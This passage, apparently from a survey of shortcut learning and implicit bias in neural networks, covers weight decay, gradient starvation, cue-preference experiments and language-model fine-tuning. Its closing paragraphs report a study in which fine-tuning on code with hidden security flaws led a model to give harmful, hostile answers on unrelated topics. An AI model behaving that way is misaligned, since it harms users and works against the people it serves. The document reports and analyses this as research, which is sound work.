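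The theory predicts that $C$ without a penalty depends on the activation function, and Bombari and Mondelli checked this with 400 components in each part and 2,000 examples. At $\lambda = 0$, $C$ was clearly positive with the tanh activation, for which the implied strength is about 0.05, and close to zero with an activation chosen to be almost linear, for which it is about 0.005. The tanh results resemble those of the trained network only qualitatively. The first layer of a random-features model is fixed, whereas a trained network also learns which features to extract from its inputs.

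## Theory of neural network training

In a network that trains all of its layers, an input affects the output through products of parameters from different layers. Weight decay shrinks each parameter slightly at every training step, which under plain gradient descent is equivalent to an L2 penalty. In a one-layer linear model, this penalty gives ridge regression, which splits weight evenly between identical copies of an input. When the weight on an input is a product of parameters, the same penalty can leave the split undetermined or put all the weight on one copy, depending on how the network connects its units.

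### What weight decay does to input weights

In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own chain of units leading to the output. With two layers, the weight on an input is $w = uv$, and the penalty on the two factors satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(u^2 + v^2) \ge \lambda\,\lvert uv\rvert = \lambda\,\lvert w\rvert,$$

with equality when $u$ and $v$ have the same size. The fit depends only on the product, so the best model always uses the cheapest factors, and the penalty on $w$ becomes the lasso penalty. Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, proves that the two problems have the same minimum and computes lasso estimates by alternating between two ridge regressions. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) develops the idea into a general way of fitting sparse models with ordinary gradient-based training.

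Hoff also proves that with $D$ factors, and $\lambda/D$ in place of $\lambda/2$, the penalty becomes $\lambda\lvert w\rvert^{2/D}$. Four layers therefore give an exponent of ½, and the best model puts all its weight on one copy. With three or more factors, a network whose factors start too close to zero can get stuck there and learn nothing, because the penalty shrinks them faster than fitting the data increases them.

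A fully connected network behaves differently because its hidden units receive both copies. Suppose a unit gives them weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ and passes the result to the output with weight $a$. It contributes $(av_1, av_2)$ to the input weights $(w_1, w_2)$, and the smallest penalty for this contribution is $\lambda$ times the length of that vector. *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) shows that the minimum penalty for a two-layer linear network is $\lambda$ times the smallest possible sum of these lengths over the hidden units. If every unit receives every input, the smallest sum is $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, which a single unit achieves. The even split again has the smallest penalty, with a weight of 0.482 on each copy at a penalty strength of 0.1.

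Dai and colleagues derive the penalties for several architectures. The table applies them to two copies whose weights sum to 1.

| Linear network | Penalty on the input weights | Cost of an even split, relative to using one copy |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 0.50 |
| Two layers, diagonal | $\lvert w_1\rvert + \lvert w_2\rvert$ | 1.00 |
| Four layers, diagonal | $\lvert w_1\rvert^{1/2} + \lvert w_2\rvert^{1/2}$ | 1.41 |
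| Two layers, fully connected | $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$ | 0.71 |
| Two layers, convolutional | $(\lvert w_1 + w_2\rvert + \lvert w_1 - w_2\rvert)/\sqrt 2$ | 0.50 |

The convolutional network takes a two-pixel image and has a filter that covers both pixels. Its penalty is lasso applied to the Fourier transform of the weights, which for two pixels consists of their sum and their difference. An even split has a low penalty because the difference is zero. Dai and colleagues also prove that weight decay in a linear network can never be equivalent to an elastic net, and that it produces a penalty with exponent $p$ only if $2/p$ is a whole number, which rules out all values between 1 and 2.

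Most practical networks are nonlinear, and a common hidden unit is the ReLU neuron, which outputs $a\max(0, w \cdot x)$. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, point out that multiplying $w$ by a positive number and dividing $a$ by the same number leaves this output unchanged. Weight decay favors the scaling with the smallest penalty, which is $\lvert a\rvert$ times the length of $w$. A neuron that weights both copies of an input equally therefore has 0.71 times the penalty of a neuron that produces the same output from one copy. Two neurons that each use a different copy and produce half of the output have the same total penalty as one neuron that uses a single copy. Weight decay therefore favors sharing weight between inputs within a neuron.

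Weight decay favours having few neurons, at least if it includes the bias, the constant that each neuron adds to its input. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) proves this for networks with one input and one hidden layer. Such a network computes a line with kinks, and a kink at position $x$ adds the size of its change in slope times $\sqrt{1 + x^2}$ to the penalty. A single kink at 0 that raises the slope by 1 adds 1. Two kinks at −1 and 1 that each raise the slope by ½ give the same function outside the interval between them, but add 1.41 in total. If weight decay leaves out the biases, both versions add 1. Splitting a neuron into several smaller ones with kinks at the same position doesn't change the penalty, so weight decay limits the number of distinct neurons rather than their total number.

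For ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, Ongie and Parhi prove that the implied penalty is not convex. The average of two functions with equal penalties can have a higher penalty than either, as with exponents below 1. Zou and Hastie's averaging argument for an even split between copies still holds in any network with a fully connected first layer, however many layers follow. A hidden unit that gives the copies weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ receives $(c_1 + c_2)s$, so replacing unequal weights with their average lowers the penalty without changing the fit. The two copies therefore have equal first-layer weights at any minimum.

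### Growth from a small start

Training also favours some solutions when there is no penalty at all. Take the inputs $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = 1.1s$ with the label $y = s$, and let $r = 1 - w_1 - 1.1w_2$ be the part of the signal that the model leaves unexplained. In a single-layer model, gradient descent with very small steps on half the squared error changes the weights at the rates

$$\dot w_1 = r, \qquad \dot w_2 = 1.1\,r.$$

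If both weights start at zero, $w_2$ is always 1.1 times $w_1$. After training, the first input contributes 45% of the prediction and the second 55%, the same shares as under ridge regression.

Now let each weight be a square, $w_i = u_i^2$, and train $u_i$. This is a two-layer diagonal network whose two factors start out equal and therefore stay equal. The gradient for $u_i$ contains $u_i$ itself, and the rates become

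$$\dot w_1 = 4\,w_1 r, \qquad \dot w_2 = 4.4\,w_2 r.$$

Each weight now grows in proportion to its current size, and the second weight's growth rate is 10% higher. If both start at one millionth, by the time the model fits the data the first has grown by a factor of about 210,000 and the second by about 720,000. The weights are then 0.21 and 0.72, and the inputs supply 21% and 79% of the prediction. Both weights stop growing at the same time because they share the error $r$, so the slower one cannot catch up.

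A smaller start means that the weights must grow by a larger factor, which gives the difference in rates more time to compound. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse a version in which each weight is a difference of two squares. Both squares start at the same value $\alpha^2$, so the weight itself starts at zero whatever the scale. Applied to the two inputs above, their result gives these shares:

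| Starting size of each square | Share from $x_1 = s$ | Share from $x_2 = 1.1s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 61% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 21% | 79% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 7% | 93% |
| $10^{-24}$ | 1% | 99% |

Woodworth and colleagues prove that if training fits the data perfectly, it arrives at the solution that minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha^2\, q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}.$$

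With a large initialization, this is proportional to the sum of squared weights, as in ridge. As the initialization shrinks toward zero, it approaches the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in lasso, which would use only $x_2$. It approaches this limit extremely slowly with two factors, as the table shows, but much faster with three. If $w_i = u_i^3$ and both weights start at one millionth, $x_2$ supplies 99.9% of the prediction.

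Exact copies have the same growth rate, so their final weights can differ only if their starting values do. With two factors, a copy that starts twice as large ends up twice as large. With three factors, a weight grows faster than in proportion to its size, and the copy that started twice as large ends up with 99.99% of the weight.

These lopsided splits require each input to have its own path through the network. In a fully connected first layer, the gradient for the weight on $x_2$ is always 1.1 times the gradient for the weight on $x_1$, whatever the later layers do. If both weights start close to zero, $x_1$ supplies 45% of what every hidden unit receives and $x_2$ supplies 55%, just as in a single-layer model. If the inputs are identical, the two gradients are equal, so any difference between the starting weights persists unless weight decay gradually removes it. The compounding argument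 therefore applies poorly to two table columns that feed the same hidden units. It may apply better to cues such as colour and shape, if a network extracts them through largely separate units, but the theorems for diagonal networks do not cover that case.

### Depth, loss and training time

Weight decay and small starting weights both lead to lasso in a two-layer diagonal network, but their effects differ in deeper ones. When each coefficient is a product of $D$ weights, weight decay penalizes the coefficient's absolute value raised to the power $2/D$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that training with squared error and no penalty, from vanishingly small starting weights, leads to the lasso solution in both two-layer and deeper networks.

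Training without a penalty and training with weak weight decay can lead to models that use different inputs. Suppose the label is the sum of two independent inputs, $y = a + b$, and the data include a third input equal to $0.4(a + b)$. A model can fit the label by giving $a$ and $b$ a weight of 1 each, or by giving the third input a weight of 2.5. Training without a penalty favors the smaller sum of absolute weights, which is 2 for the first model and 2.5 for the second, so it leads to the model that uses $a$ and $b$. When each weight is a product of three factors, weak weight decay favors the smaller sum of absolute weights raised to the power 2/3. That sum is 2 for the first model and about 1.84 for the second, so the best model uses only the third input.

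The loss function matters too. Woodworth and colleagues note that training a classifier with the logistic loss, even without a penalty, again corresponds to the exponent $2/D$. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing under this loss for as long as training continues, so their starting values eventually become negligible. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that infinitely long training removes the influence of the starting scale, even when it is large. Real training stops much earlier, so both the starting scale and the stopping time affect the result.

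It is hard to say where a practical network falls between these extremes. Increasing a network's width has an effect similar to starting with larger parameter values. In very wide networks, the parameters may barely change during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In the experiments of Woodworth and colleagues with deep non-linear networks, standard starting values put the networks on the edge of this regime. Theory for the limit of very small starting values therefore probably overstates how strongly ordinary training favours one cue.

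### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss. For one example it is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the model's output multiplied by the label, coded as −1 or 1. The example's gradient is proportional to $1/(1 + e^m)$. This factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided but only 0.007 at a margin of 5, so a confidently classified example has about 1/75 as much influence on training as an undecided one. The factor is the same whichever feature produced the margin, so once one feature is enough to classify most examples confidently, those examples provide almost no gradient for learning any other feature.

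*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it as frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. It also showed that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the time needed to reach a given confidence on a class is roughly inversely proportional to the class's frequency and to the size of its inputs. The network would reach that confidence in about a sixth of the time on a class with three times as many examples and inputs twice as large. The derivation assumes that each class consists of one repeated example and that the classes activate different neurons from the start, so it covers only a small part of what happens in real training.

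Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the effect a formal definition. A feature in their sense is a principal direction of the network's gradients across the training examples. It has a strength $s_j$, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that the network would respond more to $j$ if $i$ were weaker. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the two are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of each. In a numerical check with two examples, they held one feature's strength at 2 and raised the other's from 2 to 6, and the response to the first feature fell steadily. Under squared error, a linearised network would fit such features independently of each other.

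The proof assumes a network so wide that it stays close to its linear approximation, and it relies on further approximations for small coupling. The theorem doesn't cover how a model divides weight between copies of an input, because in a linear model two copies vary along a single direction and so count as one feature. It applies to cues that differ from each other in some examples, such as the joint and the hospital tag in a radiograph.

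Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two versions of the data. In the first version, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. For the second, they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line separates the classes with a margin of 0.1. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary passed very close to the data.

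They then tried to restore the curved boundary with weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation (which rescales the activations within each batch of examples). They also tried training for longer, changing the architecture or the coordinate system, and replacing gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. None of these changes restored the curved boundary. The boundaries they report for the regularisers are averages over ten runs.

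This is consistent with linear regression, where an L2 penalty and dropout on the inputs both spread weight across inputs that carry the same information on the same scale. Here, by contrast, the horizontal coordinate is enough to classify every training point, and the vertical one only widens the margin. The failure of weight decay also agrees with the theorem, whose loss function already includes an L2 penalty on the parameters. The experiment used one synthetic task, so it does not show that these methods never affect which cue a network uses.

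Pezeshki and colleagues succeeded by replacing the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the squared outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. Because this penalises large outputs, the network gains less from becoming more confident through a feature it has already learned. In the linearised theory, this removes the interaction between features, and in the crescent example the network learned the curved boundary. They add that starvation can be useful, because it may keep a network from overfitting to weak features when the dominant one also works on new data.

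A linearised network can reweight the features it starts with but cannot learn new ones, so a theory of shortcuts should ideally avoid linearisation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) takes a step in this direction by proving that stochastic gradient descent learns a spurious feature first in a non-linear problem, the XOR model, where the label depends on whether two inputs agree. The most closely related earlier proof used squared error and a linearisation.

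### Which neurons carry a feature

Competition for a shared error also takes place between neurons. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, shows that its outcome can depend on something invisible in the network's initial predictions. Because a ReLU neuron's output depends only on the product of its scales, a neuron can start with a large output weight $a$ and a short input vector $w$, or the reverse, and compute exactly the same function. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the imbalance

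$$\delta = a^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$$

never changes, while the direction of $w$ turns at a rate proportional to $a/\lVert w\rVert$. A neuron with a large positive imbalance can therefore turn towards a useful feature much faster than one with a large negative imbalance.

In Wang's main example, the target is a single ReLU feature, and eight neurons start with the same direction and each contribute one eighth of the output. When all eight have the same imbalance, they all learn the feature and keep equal contributions. When one has an imbalance of 32 and the other seven have −32, the first neuron initially turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It learns the feature and removes the error before the other seven have turned noticeably, and their contributions then shrink to zero. The network ends up computing the same function in both cases.

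Wang proves this for Gaussian inputs, squared error, a sufficiently large imbalance and a starting direction within 60 degrees of the target. The proof assumes training on the whole population of examples, with continuous or small steps. In simulations with finite samples, the same neuron learned the feature in every run. Another experiment used two target features and eight neurons with different starting directions. When one neuron of the pair given the positive imbalance started near each feature, changing the pair changed which neurons learned the features in all 20 runs at every imbalance tested. When both started nearer the same feature, other neurons sometimes kept part of the second feature. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially, so it would weaken the effect in long training runs.

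The result concerns neurons, not inputs. The two networks in the main example compute the same function, so any given input matters as much to one as to the other, and its gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values would be identical in both. Scoring individual neurons, however, would identify eight equally important ones in one network and a single important one in the other.

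## Experiments on which cue a network picks

A cue is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, from which a model can predict the label. Two cues can occupy the same pixels, and a network has to extract a cue before it can use it. Most theorems about neural network training cover linear units, very wide layers or very small starting weights, so researchers run experiments to find out which cue an ordinary network uses. They train the network on data in which several cues predict the label equally well, then test it on examples in which the cues disagree.

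### The shared design

Suppose that in the training images every circle is red and labelled 1, every square is green and labelled 2, and every triangle is blue and labelled 3. A network can get all the labels right from the colour, the shape or both. If it then labels a red triangle 1, it has followed the colour, whereas a label of 3 means it has followed the shape.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, turned this idea into a general recipe. There are $K$ cues with $L$ possible values each, and $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is a random image whose cues have the values $i_1,\dots,i_K$. The training set contains only images in which all the values are equal, and that value is the label. The test set contains every combination equally often. The network's accuracy for cue $k$ is

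$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\bigl[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\bigr],$$

where each index runs from 1 to $L$. Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations, and the two cues agree in three of them. A network that follows only colour therefore scores 1 for colour and 1/3 for shape. If it followed colour in half of the conflicting combinations and shape in the other half, it would score 2/3 for both. Low scores for every cue suggest that the network uses something the experimenter has not measured. Researchers say that a network prefers a cue if its predictions follow that cue more often than the others.

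### Redundant pairs

In an earlier study, *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured preference differently. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of 4,900 images in which shape was redundant with either colour or texture. Then they froze each network and trained a linear classifier to recover each cue from the activations in the network's upper layers. They call a cue decodable to the extent that the linear classifier can recover it.

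When colour and shape were redundant, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet, and shape much less well. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was easier to decode than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable cue was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

The order also matched how well Hermann and Lampinen could decode the cues from networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Some cues are already more usable than others in the upper layers of an untrained network, and training seems to build on this difference. Three cues have only six possible orders, so the match alone could be due to chance.

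Another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments shows that a cue can be decodable from a network that doesn't rely on it. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits, half carrying an easy cue that a single linear layer can extract and half carrying a hard cue that requires an exclusive-or computation. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure how much a five-layer network relied on each cue, they tested it on data in which the other cue was uninformative. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time. The easy cue stayed fairly decodable even when it had no relation to the label, so decoding alone would have been a poor guide to what the network used.

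Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions when more complicated ones would fit as well or better. Hermann and Lampinen cite a similar observation from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) that networks may prefer simple cues, such as linear ones, even when harder cues are more reliable.

### Several cues at once

Scimeca and colleagues studied more than two cues at once and used images with conflicting cues to test which one a network relied on. They first used DSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a black background, and added four colours. Colour, scale, shape and orientation were redundant cues, with three values each. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, ten times each from different random weights.

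All three kinds of network scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% for each of the other cues, which is what a network that used only colour would score. ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

The second dataset, UTKFace, contains 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. No cue dominated as strongly as in the first dataset, but all three kinds of network followed ethnicity most, then gender, then age. None of the three cues was enough to explain the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where the cues agreed, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue. Scimeca and colleagues interpret the preference for ethnicity as a preference for skin colour, but their experiment can't confirm this because the groups may differ in other visible ways.

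When the top-ranked cue varied at random and so no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on the next cue in the ranking, which was scale in DSprites and gender in UTKFace. The order of the remaining cues did not change. An engineer who removes one shortcut from the training data should therefore expect the network to use the next easiest cue, which may also be spurious.

### Simplicity as an explanation

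Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to use colour because far more settings of the weights classify by colour than by a cue such as orientation. To study cues that networks normally don't use, they trained ResNet-20 on images with every combination of cues, labelled by one chosen cue. They then measured how the loss on images with agreeing cues changed as they moved the weights away from their trained values. The loss stayed low over a wide area around the colour classifier and rose steeply around the orientation classifier.

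Scimeca and colleagues also shifted the trained weights by random amounts and resumed training on images in which all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after a large shift. Networks that had used another cue increasingly switched to colour as the shift grew. They treat the size of the shift needed to change the cue as a measure of how much of the weight space leads to the original cue.

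This explanation nearly restates what it is meant to explain. If training leads to colour from a larger region of starting weights, training from random weights will usually lead to colour, but that does not explain why the region is larger. The measurements also don't match the preferences perfectly. The region for shape was larger than the region for scale, although ResNet-20 preferred scale. In the face data, the loss was steeper around the gender classifier than around the age classifier, although the networks preferred gender.

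The explanation for the size of these regions is descriptive complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Earlier theoretical work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of a network with random weights computing a function $f$ obeys roughly

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of $f$, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Scimeca and colleagues approximated it. They varied the width of ResNet-20 and recorded the number of parameters in the smallest version that could memorise a cue's labels with a training error below 1%.

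| Cue in DSprites | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet-20's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 |

This evidence is better because each network learned one cue alone, so the parameter counts don't depend on which cue a network prefers when several are available. Four cues have 24 possible orders, so an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the counts and the preferences come from the same kind of network and training. They show that the cues a small ResNet learns easily on their own are also the ones it prefers when several are available, but not that this preference is determined by program length, which doesn't depend on any particular network.

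The explanation is circular for faces. Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity only for DSprites, so the main reason to think ethnicity is a simple cue is that the networks preferred it. The inequality also sets only an upper limit on how often random weights produce a given function. It implies that random weights rarely produce complex functions, but not that they often produce every simple one, or that training produces functions in the same proportions.

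### Predictivity and availability

A stronger test of an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the preference changes too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) did this by separating a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it.

In their artificial data, the label $y$ is −1 or 1, and there are two cues, a potential shortcut $z_s$ and a core cue $z_c$. Within each class, each cue has a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance 1. The predictivity of a cue is the probability that its sign matches the label, which is 90% for $\mu_i = 1.28$ and 85% for $\mu_i = 1.04$. The network doesn't receive the cues directly. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers,

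$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input, and so presumably more available, without making it more predictive.

Because both cues are noisy, even an ideal classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with the best linear classifier for the same data. They present $n = 900$ points that cover all combinations of the two cues and compute

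$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\Bigl|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Bigr| - \Bigl|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Bigr|\Bigr),$$

with the network's decisions $\hat y_i$ coded as −1 or 1. This is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut, −1 for a model that uses only the core cue and 0 for a model that uses them equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier. The cues had a covariance of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 85% for the shortcut and 90% for the core cue, the best classifier then gives the core cue about 2.5 times as much weight.

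Networks with eight hidden layers preferred the more available cue when the two were equally predictive. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with depth in an experiment where the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core cue and had a predictivity of 85%. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than networks with linear units, and the linear networks came close to the best classifier.

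The scale of the cues affects a linear network less here than when two inputs carry exactly the same signal. These two cues often disagree, so only one solution minimizes squared error. That solution makes the same predictions whatever the scale of the cues, and a linear network will approach it if it trains for long enough.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, which behave like a regression with a fixed similarity function between examples, called the neural tangent kernel. They asked how much the learned function would change if one cue became slightly larger. For linear units, both cues have the same effect. For ReLU units, the first eight derivatives are the same for both cues, and the ninth differs in proportion to

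$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2.$$

When the cues are equally predictive, the network is therefore more sensitive to the larger one. The formula also implies that a cue with 85% predictivity outweighs one with 90% once it is 1.24 times as large, but that number is unreliable. The proof approximates the kernel with a quadratic function and assumes that the cues vary very little within each class. Under that assumption, both cues would predict the label almost perfectly. The theorem gives the direction of the bias in a simplified network, and the experiments are better evidence for its size.

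In images, a cue's availability can depend on its area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and used the colour of each shape as a cue. A ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive. This may help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

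The researchers tested that idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The type of bird predicted the label in 99% of the training images. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with a mismatched background fell much faster than it would have for the best classifier. Accuracy rose again when they trained networks on images with larger birds, partly missing backgrounds, or grey backgrounds. Attribution maps for a few test images were consistent with this, highlighting the background for a network trained on small birds and the bird for a network trained on large ones.

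These experiments define availability independently of which cue the network prefers, because the experimenter sets the size of an object or the colour of a background before training. Nobody has a comparable measure for unmodified photographs, so calling a cue "available" because a network uses it more than its predictivity warrants only restates the result.

### The amount of training data

If simple cues had a fixed advantage, more data would make no difference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose instead that a network behaves like someone trying to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts. One specifies a model $p$ and costs $L(p)$ bits. The other corrects the model's errors, and its cost grows with the number of examples $N$:

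$$L(p) + N\cdot\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

Let a simple model have a cost of $L_1$ and need $c_1$ bits per example for corrections, and let a complex one have a higher cost $L_2$ but need only $c_2$ bits per example. The complex model gives the shorter description once

$$N > \frac{L_2 - L_1}{c_1 - c_2}.$$

Suppose that colour matches the label in 75% of examples, while the shape of a digit determines it completely. Correcting the colour model takes 0.81 bits per example, and correcting the shape model takes none. If the shape model takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the network switches from colour to shape at about 1,230 examples. If colour were right 90% of the time, corrections would take 0.47 bits per example, and the network would switch at about 2,130 examples. The more accurate the shortcut, the more data the network needs before it switches. If both cues predict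 the label perfectly, neither model needs corrections, so no amount of data will make the network switch from the simpler cue.

The same reasoning may explain why Hermann and Lampinen's network relied more on an easy cue that was right 80% of the time than on a hard one that was right 90% of the time. Over their 256 training examples, the hard cue would save only about 65 bits of corrections, which may be fewer than the extra bits needed to describe it.

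Marty and colleagues tested the theory with small fully connected networks trained to classify whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one setting, colour was a simple but imperfect cue and the digit's shape was a perfect one. Networks used colour when the training set was small and shape when it was large. In another setting, the label contradicted the digit in 15% of examples, and colour was uninformative on its own. Each image also had a watermark from one of two sets of 50 patterns. The set determined whether red meant a high or a low label, so watermark and colour together predicted the label perfectly, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape when the training set was of intermediate size and on the watermark and colour when it was large enough. More data therefore moved networks away from a simple shortcut in the first setting, but towards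 a complex one in the second, which would fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

The switch between cues was located by finding the training-set size at which one cue's permutation importance overtook the other's. Predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976 across settings that varied in the amount of noise and the number of watermarks. The theory, which considers only models that use separate cues, predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually.

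The predictions depend on each model's description length, which Marty and colleagues estimated by training the same kind of network on more and more examples in which only one cue was informative, and adding up its excess loss. By this measure, a model has a short description if the network learns it from few examples. The estimate doesn't depend on which cue the network picks when several are informative, so the close match between predictions and results is a success for the theory. But it is based on how fast this network learns each cue alone, so it can't be used to predict which cues would be simple for a different network.

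### Language models and pretraining

Marty and colleagues' account implies that pretraining should change which cue a network uses. The description no longer has to include structure the network has already learned, so a complex cue can need only a short description by the time fine-tuning starts. They did not test this, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) also argues that pretrained networks can favour entirely different solutions from networks trained from scratch.

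In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences in which a grammatical property and a surface property predicted the label equally well. The models learned to represent the grammatical properties after a little pretraining, but relied on them with some regularity only after about 30 billion words.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 by putting 16 ambiguous examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. In one task, positive film reviews had one label and negative restaurant reviews the other. On reviews in which topic and sentiment disagreed, GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment, a cue that would be hard to learn from 16 reviews without pretraining. On tasks that compare two texts, the base model tended to follow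 surface cues such as shared words, while a version with additional training on instructions tended to follow the meaning. The two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction training may not fully explain the difference in their behaviour.

A newer test, reported by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, resembles the two-copy problem more closely. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 200 examples of the form $(y - 2,\ y + 2) \to y$. The model could learn to add 2 to the first number or to subtract 2 from the second. For the input (17, 5), these rules give 19 and 3. On such conflicting inputs, the model followed the first number 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7% of the time. Neither rule won outright, perhaps because the two are about equally simple as arithmetic.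 The first number was always in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the preference could concern either position or language. Adding instructions to the training prompts to use one number or the other did not reliably determine which one the model used. After training with an instruction to use the first number, the model followed that number only 54.2% of the time when the instruction was removed.

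Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to choose among five diagnoses for written patient histories. Some training histories included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. Adding a wrong suggestion to the test cases lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0%, although the clinical evidence was the same. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop, because language models may follow suggestions without it. Pretraining did not stop the model from relying on a cue that was often wrong.

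Poor performance on conflicting examples can also mean that a model has lost an ability rather than switched cues. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which follows language models during pretraining, controls for this by testing rules, such as using "she" after a feminine cue, both where they conflict with a surface cue and where they agree with it. It counts a rule as displaced only if the model still handles the cases where the two agree.

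Hermann and Lampinen's finding about untrained networks has a parallel in pretrained ones. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) fine-tuned language models on facts the models could already recall, such as the continent of each city, but replaced the answers with arbitrary words. They tested, for example, whether a model trained to answer "crab" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich. Models generalized best on facts that a linear classifier could read from their activations before fine-tuning. Across 70 kinds of fact, the correlation between linear readability and generalization was 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the facts, how common the subjects were and how many examples and answers there were. When a fine-tuned model answered wrongly, it often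 gave an answer that the linear classifier had ranked highly. No two cues competed in this experiment, so it shows which information a model can readily generalize from but not which cue it would use if several were available.

Pretraining can also make unwanted properties easy to learn. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of shortcut learning to a result by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws and found that it then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Every training example was consistent with both writing insecure code and acting like someone with malicious intent, and questions on other topics separate the two. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the same insecure code came with an educational purpose,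 which suggests that the model had learned the implied intent as well as the task.

In the study by Betley and colleagues, the redundancy is in what the model learns to produce, not in its inputs, so the parallel with colour and shape is loose. The study still shows a limit of testing with conflicting examples, because researchers can build these only for cues they have thought of, and the misbehaviour it found came as a surprise.

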